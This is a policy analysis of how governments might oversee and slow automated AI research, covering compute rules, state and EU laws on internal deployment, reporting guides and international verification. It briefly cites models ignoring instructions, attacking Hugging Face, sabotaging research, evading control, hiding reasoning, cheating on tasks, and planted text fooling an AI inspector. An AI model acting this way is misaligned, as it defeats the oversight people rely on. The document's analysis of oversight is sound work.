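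The first minimum has a loophole. A company could have a friendly customer use its model to produce training data, then buy the data. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

The group's own main objection to a fixed percentage is that most of the extra time gained by slowing research would come while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the models themselves can help with safety research.

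### Limits on the models that do research

As an alternative, AI Futures Project would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before it helped build its successors, and any sabotage of research by a model capable of it would be delayed. The rule also has the most effect when progress is fastest, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate research have little reason to oppose it.

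Amodei's waiting periods work similarly. The table again assumes that task length doubles every four months. Its last column gives the maximum number of model generations in a year that could each help build the next if training took no time.

| Wait | Growth in task length during the wait | Most generations per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | 1.1-fold | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.4-fold | 6 |
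| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 4 |
| Nine months | 4.8-fold | 1.3 |

As long as a new generation takes months to build, 14 days makes little difference. It would start to matter if AI shortened the whole cycle to a few weeks. The nine-month rule would have a large effect immediately, because researchers would be using models that could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest ones can.

To enforce any of these waits, an auditor has to decide whether a model's activity counts as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily.

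### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project's preferred option in principle is a legal limit on risk itself. Several outside assessors with access like an employee's would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit such as 1 per cent per month.

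This figure comes from an example with three leading companies. At full speed, the group supposes, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It thinks that a risk ceiling could reduce this to around 40 per cent while keeping the US ahead of China. If each company runs a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total is

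1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

But the ceiling would slow the transition, so the companies would run the monthly risk for longer. Over 30 months, the total risk would be about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, the ceiling would have to be a little under 0.6 per cent per month. AI Futures Project admits that even 1 per cent is enormous, and thinks that staying below it might be extremely difficult. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

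In return, the ceiling would reward whatever makes AI safer, which compute minimums don't do. A company that chose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or withdrew a model that misbehaves, could move faster where it had shown that doing so was safe.

The weakness is that the result depends on who the assessors are. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 per cent. The average is about 2.1 per cent, and the company has to slow down. If someone replaces the most worried assessor with another who says 1 per cent, the average falls to about 0.7 per cent and the company is within the law, although its models haven't changed. AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the process, and warns that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Bias is hard to prove in such a judgement, whereas compute minimums apply to everyone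 equally.

All these options also face the objection that China would overtake the US. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, since much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Rules in one country could therefore gain about a year at most. The group is confident that strict limits should begin around the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

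### Gaming the trigger

Once a measurement has consequences, companies have a reason to influence it. The easiest way to lower a measure of acceleration is to choose a fast period as the baseline. In the earlier example, a faster baseline cut Anthropic's ratio from almost 1.9 to about 1.4, although the recent scores were the same. A company can also attribute its progress to new chips or extra staff. That could keep it from meeting a threshold like Anthropic's, which counts a doubling only if automation plausibly explains much of it.

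A company can get around the nine-month rule in a different way, by giving an old model better tools or more computing time for each answer. The model is still old enough to be legal, but it can then give much stronger research help. A regulator could reduce this by also limiting how well the whole system performs on research tasks, but that would bring back the problem of measuring capability.

AI Futures Project wants the government to adjust the compute minimums according to how quickly capabilities rise. This would correct a minimum that was too weak, but the group acknowledges that it also gives companies a motive to hold back in the tests. Using tests that the companies have never seen would help. Combining several kinds of evidence would also help, since a company that fakes a low benchmark score still has to account for its compute and explain its research to an auditor.

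### Telling safety research from capability research

Several of these proposals restrict research that makes models more capable while protecting research that makes them safer, but the same work often does both. For example, Anthropic's agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A good solution would help people control advanced AI and would also help a company train more advanced AI.

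Forethought suggests that a company past its warning signs should use more than twice as much inference compute on alignment as on improving capabilities. Forethought is least sure of this measure, partly because alignment work and capabilities work are hard to separate.

AI Futures Project tries to avoid the question by making companies publish the work. A company that did capability research on its safety compute would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. The group would start by requiring companies to devote at least 5 per cent of their compute to safety, low enough to do no harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise the minimum to 25 per cent if the results were good. Companies would publish code and results by default, and auditors would decide on exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. If a company had to publish too much,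 it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to protect them, and the findings would apply less well to the models it actually uses.

Publication could also spread more capability insight than the group's estimate allows for. If its figure of 5 per cent covers only what a company learns from its own safety research, three companies of equal size that read each other's work could each gain insight equivalent to up to 15 per cent of one company's compute, or less where their findings overlap. That maximum is three times what each could legally spend on its own capability research.

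## Which laws reach models that are never released

A legal limit on the speed of AI research is still only a proposal. The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed require large AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report some of what they find, but don't limit how fast they do research. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with released models in mind, so whether they cover a model that only the developer's staff use depends on details of the laws' definitions.

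### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

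AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. In this sense a developer never deploys a model that only its own staff use, and it doesn't have to publish the report that must accompany a release. But SB 53 has separate duties on internal use, which apply only to large frontier developers:

- They must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
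- The framework must also cover how they protect unreleased weights, and how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".
- Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

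Late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even the smallest company with internal-use duties, with revenue of $500 million a year, could pay the maximum penalty for a violation out of less than 18 hours' revenue.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer whose research has doubled in speed doesn't have to report that unless its own assessment treats the acceleration as a source of such a risk.

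Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That last condition excludes many incidents. When OpenAI's long-running model ignored an instruction and posted its results on GitHub, the company could reasonably have decided that this didn't show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, such as 50 deaths. The state might then have learned of the incident only when the public did, at least ten weeks after it happened.

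### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments postponed enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so its duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

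New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to register. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Because the rule covers development, a large developer must register even if it never releases its model.

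A company may be able to avoid registering by keeping its model out of New York. Once a company releases a model, New Yorkers will use it, which connects the model to the state. If the company keeps the model internal and has all its staff and computers elsewhere, it can argue that the model was never in New York. The geographic limit is therefore more useful to a company with unreleased models.

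Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Illinois's SB 315 as recently approved. Like the other two states' laws, the bill also requires developers to adopt and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

California and New York both considered requiring outside audits of AI developers, then dropped the requirement. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that there would be enough auditors by then. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how much those assessors were involved. CSIS says that New York's legislators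 removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill would make evaluation compulsory, but it was far from passing.

How much the Illinois rule will reveal about unreleased models depends on whether the evaluators can see those models, or at least the records of their use.

### The European Union

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. The law does not specify whether internal use counts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues, slightly indirectly, that internal use probably counts.

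The AI Act applies to AI *systems* that a company puts into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for its own use. For the general-purpose *models* inside those systems, the Act mentions only placing them on the market, but under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff almost always use a model as part of a system with tools, permissions and connections to the company's computers, so most internal models would count as on the market.

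The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper doubt that a company could use this exemption for AI that helps develop its commercial models. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, but this exemption would presumably end once staff start relying on the system. The argument is plausible but untested, and it depends on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

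The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act. Signatories must assess sources of systemic risk that include a model's ability to automate AI research, which SB 53 doesn't mention. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is the most useful reporting duty in any of these regimes for an overseer who wants to follow automated research.

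That information belongs in a detailed report that is due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for purely internal models, European regulators mostly get the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, under which building a model into an internal system places it on the market, so the detailed report should be due then too. A company that wants to delay the report will prefer the interpretation that internal use does not place a model on the market.

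| | California | New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; for internal-use duties, also above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same, with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | For signatories of the Code, a safety framework and perhaps a detailed report to the AI Office |
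| Time to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Not under the Act itself |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

All three laws still use training compute to decide which developers or models to cover, even for duties unrelated to how a model was trained. A company whose largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to report to California on its agents, even if they do most of its research.

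### Three gaps, and what has changed since

Kwon and Casper identified three ways internal models can escape oversight. They wrote in January 2026, before New York finished amending its law and Illinois approved its own.

California and New York both require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without taking part in government evaluations, but it defines deployment as letting the system leave the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not apply to a company that skipped the evaluations and used the system only for its own research.

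Later law has done little about this, although New York's registration duty does cover models in development. Pozza and colleagues note that the act gives a new state office the power to make rules, which the office could perhaps use to define "extensively".

Another gap is that assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be very different, but the company has classed each change as too small to report. The EU's Code requires an update when a model gets more tools or computing power and this materially changes the company's case that the model is safe, but the company decides when that has happened.

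No later law sets an outside standard for what counts as a material change. The Illinois evaluators may help if they look at how a developer decided which changes were material. Otherwise, a regulator has to wait for the next quarterly summary, which needn't include the test results behind it.

The last gap is that regulators don't know whom to ask or what to ask for. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but only from companies it knows are covered, and it has no reason to ask a company that has never released anything. New York's register partly solves this by showing which companies are developing frontier models, though not which models they have. Not knowing which models exist is the more serious problem for now, because officials can probably name the few frontier developers but could easily have missed one of Anthropic's unreleased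 models.

Kwon and Casper also discuss remedies. The law could apply to any system that does important work the company relies on, wherever it runs. That would target the right systems, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work. Or the law could apply once a model has used a certain amount of inference compute inside the company, which is easier to check. If 30,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model with 400 billion parameters, they perform about

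30,000 × 50 × (8 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second

and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 96 days. A limit of 10^24 would catch them in under ten days. But it would catch agents that tidy up the billing software just as quickly as agents that design the next model.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Many of these disputes arise because the law has to decide what counts as a model and what counts as deploying one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead, which would mostly avoid them. The law would apply to a company because of characteristics such as its research spending, and the company's duties would cover its risky activities as a whole. Dean Ball wrote the paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, before joining the White House's science and technology office.

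A main argument for overseeing developers rather than individual models is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a company that guarded it badly. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep a laboratory safe, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a weak model trained on that secret information. A regulator who assesses each model separately might find nothing wrong with either.

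Banks and insurers already face rules that apply to the company as a whole. It makes sense to approve medicines one at a time, because a medicine normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A bank's products, however, can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank. An internal model that the company changes every day is more like a bank's products than a medicine.

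Under entity-based rules, it also doesn't matter what counts as a new model. The company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or using. Between these reports, it would also report any big decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, whether it called the change a new model, an update or a different training method. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company that had transformed its system during February would have to report the change even if it still called the system the same model.

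Automated research increases the advantage of laws based on companies over laws based on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model above the compute threshold that discovers a much better design, which its developer then uses to train a new model with compute below the threshold. Under a law based on models, regulators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because the first one was, and how much of the discovery was the first model's own work. A law based on companies covers both models regardless of the answers.

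They considered applying the law directly to models with dangerous capabilities, but researchers don't agree on how to measure those, and companies would have a reason not to look for them. Their sample text therefore covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and the test could instead use spending on compute, or combine the two.

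The table applies three tests to four invented companies that each spend more than $100 million a year on training. The test in the last column comes from ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes a federal law that would cover only companies with both a 10^26 FLOP model and $100 million in yearly training costs.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | Research spending | California's internal-use duties | $1 billion research test | ARI's test |
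| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established developer | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $6 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no products | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Developer with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small, efficient developer | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | $300 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

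California's duties on internal use have their oddest result for a laboratory with no products. Such a company is the most likely to keep its models to itself, but doing so leaves it without revenue and therefore exempt from those duties. The duties could still apply if it had a rich parent company, since the revenue of affiliates counts. Otherwise, a start-up living on investors' money could run the most advanced internal model in the world without sending the state any quarterly summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

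A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting into several companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. The split would also be hard to hide because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A high threshold is partly meant to spare small firms, but it also leaves out the last company in the table. If that company found a way to build something dangerous for $300 million, it would meet none of the three tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading firms, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They think society would still need to watch the leading firms, because the most advanced systems would bring risks of their own.

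Their definition of covered research would also be open to dispute. It includes work that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at models with a wide range of abilities comparable to human thought, and a company could argue for years about whether its work qualifies. Automation also makes spending harder to count. A developer might spend $850 million on staff, chips and experiments and have its own agents do the rest of the research. If it values the agents' work at the $100 million it costs to run them, its total is $950 million and it is not covered. If it uses the $400 million a customer would pay, the total is $1.25 billion and it would be covered. An accounting rule could settle which figure to use, but someone would have to write it first.

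Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that using a compute threshold to bring a company under rules about its whole conduct could be a sensible intermediate step. California's law already partly does this. A single model over the threshold helps bring a company under the law, and the framework the company must then publish covers matters such as internal governance as well as its models.

### What a report on internal use should contain

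SB 53 lets developers decide what goes into a quarterly summary. In April 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a guide to reports that would suit California, New York and the EU, though it recommends considerably more than they require. Under the guide, a developer would make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the internal use of its models is acceptably safe.

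The guide covers the danger that the AI misbehaves on its own and the danger that an insider misuses, steals or sabotages it. For each, the report should discuss means, motive and opportunity, the division METR used in its study of four companies.

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI misbehaves on its own | Research and coding ability, actual contribution to the company's research, ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unobserved, cheating on tasks, misbehaviour in real use | What it may change without approval, how much bad behaviour the monitors catch |
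| Insider misuses, steals or sabotages it | How much more it helps with weapons or hacking than public models do | Background checks, security violations | How many people have access, especially to versions without safeguards, and whether the company logs their use |

Several items under "actual contribution" would let a regulator track the automation of research. The developer would report how much compute went to experiments that AI designed and how much to those that people designed. It would also compare what it spends on running AI for research with what it pays its researchers. Neither figure measures how fast the research is going, but after a year of quarterly reports a regulator could see whether AI's share was rising. An ordinary SB 53 summary doesn't have to include this information.

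Under the guide, a developer would have 14 days to write a new report whenever an internal system was riskier than anything it had released and its earlier safety case no longer held. Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so if the company had followed the guide from that date, regulators would have had the report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. If nothing important had changed, a short quarterly report would be enough. It is meant partly to catch small changes that together become risky.

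The guide also recommends that developers present the best case against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. Developers would give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a separate confidential annex, so that malicious employees can't read it.

The guide seems too generous in requiring the developer to show only that its internal use adds no meaningful risk compared with AI systems and other tools already available to the public. If a competitor releases something reckless, that baseline rises, and an internal model that was unacceptable last month may pass. The comparison makes sense for instructions that anyone can get elsewhere, but less sense for sabotage of the company's own research, because a public model doesn't have access to the company's internal systems.

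A regulator also has to trust the report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that reports are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Over-optimistic assessments will often fall under that exemption. Over-optimism is probably more common than lying, and a regulator who sees only a summary would struggle to detect either.

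### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Federal policy has mostly aimed to limit state AI laws. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge those laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national law that would override them. Attitudes changed somewhat in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The administration considered a compulsory government review before release, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with five developers to examine models before they become public, so it might never review a model that isn't released.

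The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed federal proposal for monitoring research in August 2026, while Congress was still considering several measures of its own. The proposal counts internal use as deployment. The government would set minimum safety standards and station its own examiners at the companies, as the Federal Reserve does at large banks. Private auditors could join later if there were enough good ones. In an emergency, officials could halt development or internal use for 72 hours, and would have to go to court to extend the order.

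Companies would also file confidential reports on the automation of their research every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. ARI borrowed this from the reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator. The reports would rest on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person has reviewed, with companies' own estimates only as a supplement. The government would periodically publish aggregate findings, and no company could face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure.

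This would close the largest gap in the state laws, because a company would have to report automation even if it saw no catastrophic risk. The four-day rule still needs a definition of "material change", or the company will again decide for itself what counts as one. ARI keeps the 10^26 threshold for deciding who must report, but wants regulators to review it regularly and eventually replace it with a capability test.

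On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor who examined internal models and the work they do could learn far more than is in California's quarterly summaries, but a company can give its auditor a narrower job without breaking any law.

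## What is gained and lost compared with compute-based oversight

An auditor with access to a company's research records can learn much that counting chips would not reveal, but needs much more help from the company, which has to grant that access. The table compares the two kinds of oversight on eight criteria. Compute-based oversight here includes tracking chip sales and data centres as well as setting compute thresholds.

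| | Compute-based oversight | Research monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the risk | Loose, and looser as methods improve | Closer, since it covers what models can do and what work they do |
| Early warning | Before training, but without knowing what the model will be able to do | From the first internal use, or from snapshots during training |
| Finding developers who declare nothing | Good for large data centres, poor for small ones | Very poor |
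| Dependence on cooperation | Low for finding data centres, higher for learning what the chips do | High |
| Cost and expertise | Low for a threshold, high for checking how companies use chips | High, and few people are qualified |
| Exposure of secrets | The size and rough use of a company's computing | Methods, results and plans |
| Room for political abuse | Small, since one number applies to everyone | Larger, since much depends on judgement |
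| Ease of gaming | Through efficient methods, distillation or unsettled definitions | Through the choice of baseline, categories and tests |

Research monitoring costs a regulator more with each company it covers, while a compute threshold adds very little cost per company because the developer does the calculation. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. A team of six in each, as METR has at Anthropic, would come to 30 to 60 people. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place staff inside AI companies, and the institute has proposed giving the center a total staff of 184 and a budget of $84 million a year. Ten teams of six would take up about a third of that staff. A law that also covered 90 smaller developers would need 600 people at the same team size, more than three times the center's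 proposed staff.

But compute figures are less objective than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice if a training run fails midway and restarts from an earlier point. Suppose a run uses 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and 15 per cent of that repeats lost work. Excluding the repeated work lowers the figure to about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model below the US threshold. Training compute is even harder to measure for a model that keeps learning after release, since all its later use might count as training.

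Rules that depend on somebody's judgement, such as a ceiling on risk, are easier for officials to abuse for political ends. AI Futures Project points out that a company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute rule, but the bribe would be easier to expose because the rule is clear. Chip controls can also be abused, since a government that licenses chip exports can do favours for its friends.

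### Three cases

How much these differences matter depends on whom the overseer is trying to watch.

| | Following compute | Monitoring research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large US company with an unreleased model | The training run, about 14 weeks before release, on the word of the developer and perhaps the data-centre owner | The model's abilities and uses, about six weeks before release, from company records and the assessor's own tests |
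| Small firm that distils a strong model | Nothing | Nothing directly, but perhaps a warning from the owner of the strong model |
| State-backed project abroad | A large data centre, perhaps before training begins, from intelligence | Nothing without spies |

For the large company, suppose it has 100,000 chips that together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its staff will use the model for six weeks before release. The run takes

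(2 × 10^26) / (4 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 58 days. A regulator who hears of the run when it starts therefore has a little over 14 weeks until the release. An assessor inside the company might have to wait until staff get the model, but would then find out what it can do and what work the company gives it. Access to snapshots during training would remove much of the delay.

Early notice of a training run is of little use if the law then requires companies to report the wrong things. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face. The compute thresholds in these laws cover the right sort of company, but the problem is what the laws then require those companies to do.

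For the small firm, suppose it takes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on 50 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. This requires

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) = 9 × 10^21 FLOP

which is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. Sixty-four modern chips could do it in about four days. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, this would cost about $11,000, plus whatever the firm paid for the answers.

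No regulator would place evaluators in a firm that spends $11,000 on training. The owner of the stronger model is more likely to notice the distillation, because its servers produced the 50 billion tokens, though the firm could spread its requests over many accounts. The regulator would then rely on a competitor with an obvious reason to complain. Fist and colleagues want US authorities to clarify that companies can share warnings about distillation without breaking competition law. Such warnings won't help if the stronger model has open weights, because the firm can run it on its own computers.

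Chip controls can make distillation less useful to a country that wants to compete at the frontier. Fist and colleagues explain that the smaller a model is compared with its teacher, the less it gains from the teacher's answers. They cite an American industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from distilling US models could add about seven months to the US lead. But a firm content with a 30-billion-parameter model needs so few chips that controls would hardly affect it.

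Compute-based oversight has its clearest advantage when the developer is a state-backed project. A data centre with 100,000 modern chips draws well over 100 megawatts, gives off a lot of heat and takes a long time to build. Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to look for such sites using satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. These methods don't require the project to declare anything.

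They also want the agencies to collect information on Chinese AI executives, leading researchers and laboratories' computer systems. Monitoring research through espionage might reveal more about the project than any satellite could, but the agencies would have to judge whether an informant was reliable and whether the other side had planted a message.

A project can also rent its chips in another country. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Satellites watching China would have missed those chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November 2026 restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and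 the Chinese government opposed them.

### Why access stops at the border

Within one country, access works because the government can compel testimony, seize records and punish people who lie. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce domestic rules today, without any new technology. But if Chinese officials kept an American inspector out of a laboratory, the inspector could do little except report it.

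The inspector would also learn too much, and much more than from counting chips. METR's study of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that the company then kept out of the public report. A Chinese inspector would need the same kind of evidence, and the Chinese government would want it for reasons other than oversight. The country that is ahead has more to lose from mutual access, so the US would probably be more reluctant than China.

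AI Futures Project adds that it would be harder for two governments to agree on auditors than for one government to choose them. A state that wanted to deceive the auditors could tamper with equipment before delivery.

Soviet objections to on-site inspections were a similar stumbling block for nuclear arms control, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). When the US and the Soviet Union did reach agreements in the early 1970s, they used satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence to verify them. These methods work for things that are large and hard to move, such as missile silos. The same traits make a big data centre easy to find, unlike a new training method.

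Later agreements let inspectors in under strict limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, as one of its models. The two sides would jointly watch a data centre's fence and entrances so that nobody could move chips in or out unseen. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. The paper rates joint perimeter monitoring as highly feasible and less than two years away.

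*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors who go inside a site could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitors. If a site has 1,000 racks and its operator has tampered with 20, inspectors who open 100 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and they don't have to learn what the chips are computing.

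A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further by having inspectors continuously check all chip use at declared sites. A technical body could also limit the connections between chips to prevent large training runs. The draft's notes defend continuous monitoring by citing US meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. That is a good precedent for domestic rules but a weaker one for a treaty, because the meat inspector works for the government that can close the plant.

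Compute is also a unit that the US and China both already use. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among its criteria for "critical AI". To track research progress instead, the two countries would first have to agree on what it means for AI to "lead" a research task, which American companies haven't yet agreed on among themselves.

A fixed limit on compute would still allow more capable models over time. Fist and colleagues write that the compute needed for a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year, counting gains from post-training and better tools. At that rate, a country that kept to a limit of 10^25 FLOP could, after two years, train a model as capable as one that would have needed 10^27 FLOP at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need information about each other's research to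 know by how much.

AI Futures Project proposes that both sides publish all their AI research. A country that published alone would mainly help its rivals, but under a treaty both sides would bear the loss. Publication would also make secret projects less attractive, since companies could no longer expect much advantage from ordinary projects. But it couldn't reveal a project that a government had kept secret, so the parties would still need to know how the chips were being used.

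The group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year if the US slowed down alone. A long agreement would also be dangerous, because unused chips would pile up, and each side could use them all for AI research at once if the agreement collapsed.

### The Institute for Progress and verification technology

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues wrote their report in response. They found good evidence that automation is advancing quickly, but much less about how far this will accelerate AI progress or how dangerous it will be. They therefore don't recommend slowing down now, but they want governments to be able to do so later. Six of their 23 recommendations are about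 ways to check compute.

They argue that an agreement made today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, because nobody could reliably check anything more precise. "Pacing" AI development might therefore mean pausing it in practice. With better tools, governments could forbid the most dangerous work and let companies continue with the rest. AI Futures Project similarly expects that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

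The tools are mostly those an auditor could use within one country: power meters, chips that report on the code they run, repeats of small parts of the declared work, and AI inspectors. All of them have weaknesses. An operator might disguise training as inference, though that would probably have drawbacks. Chipmakers would have to greatly improve today's reporting features. Repeating small parts of the work relies on deterrence, as a tax audit does. The host could plant text that tricks an AI inspector into giving the wrong answer.

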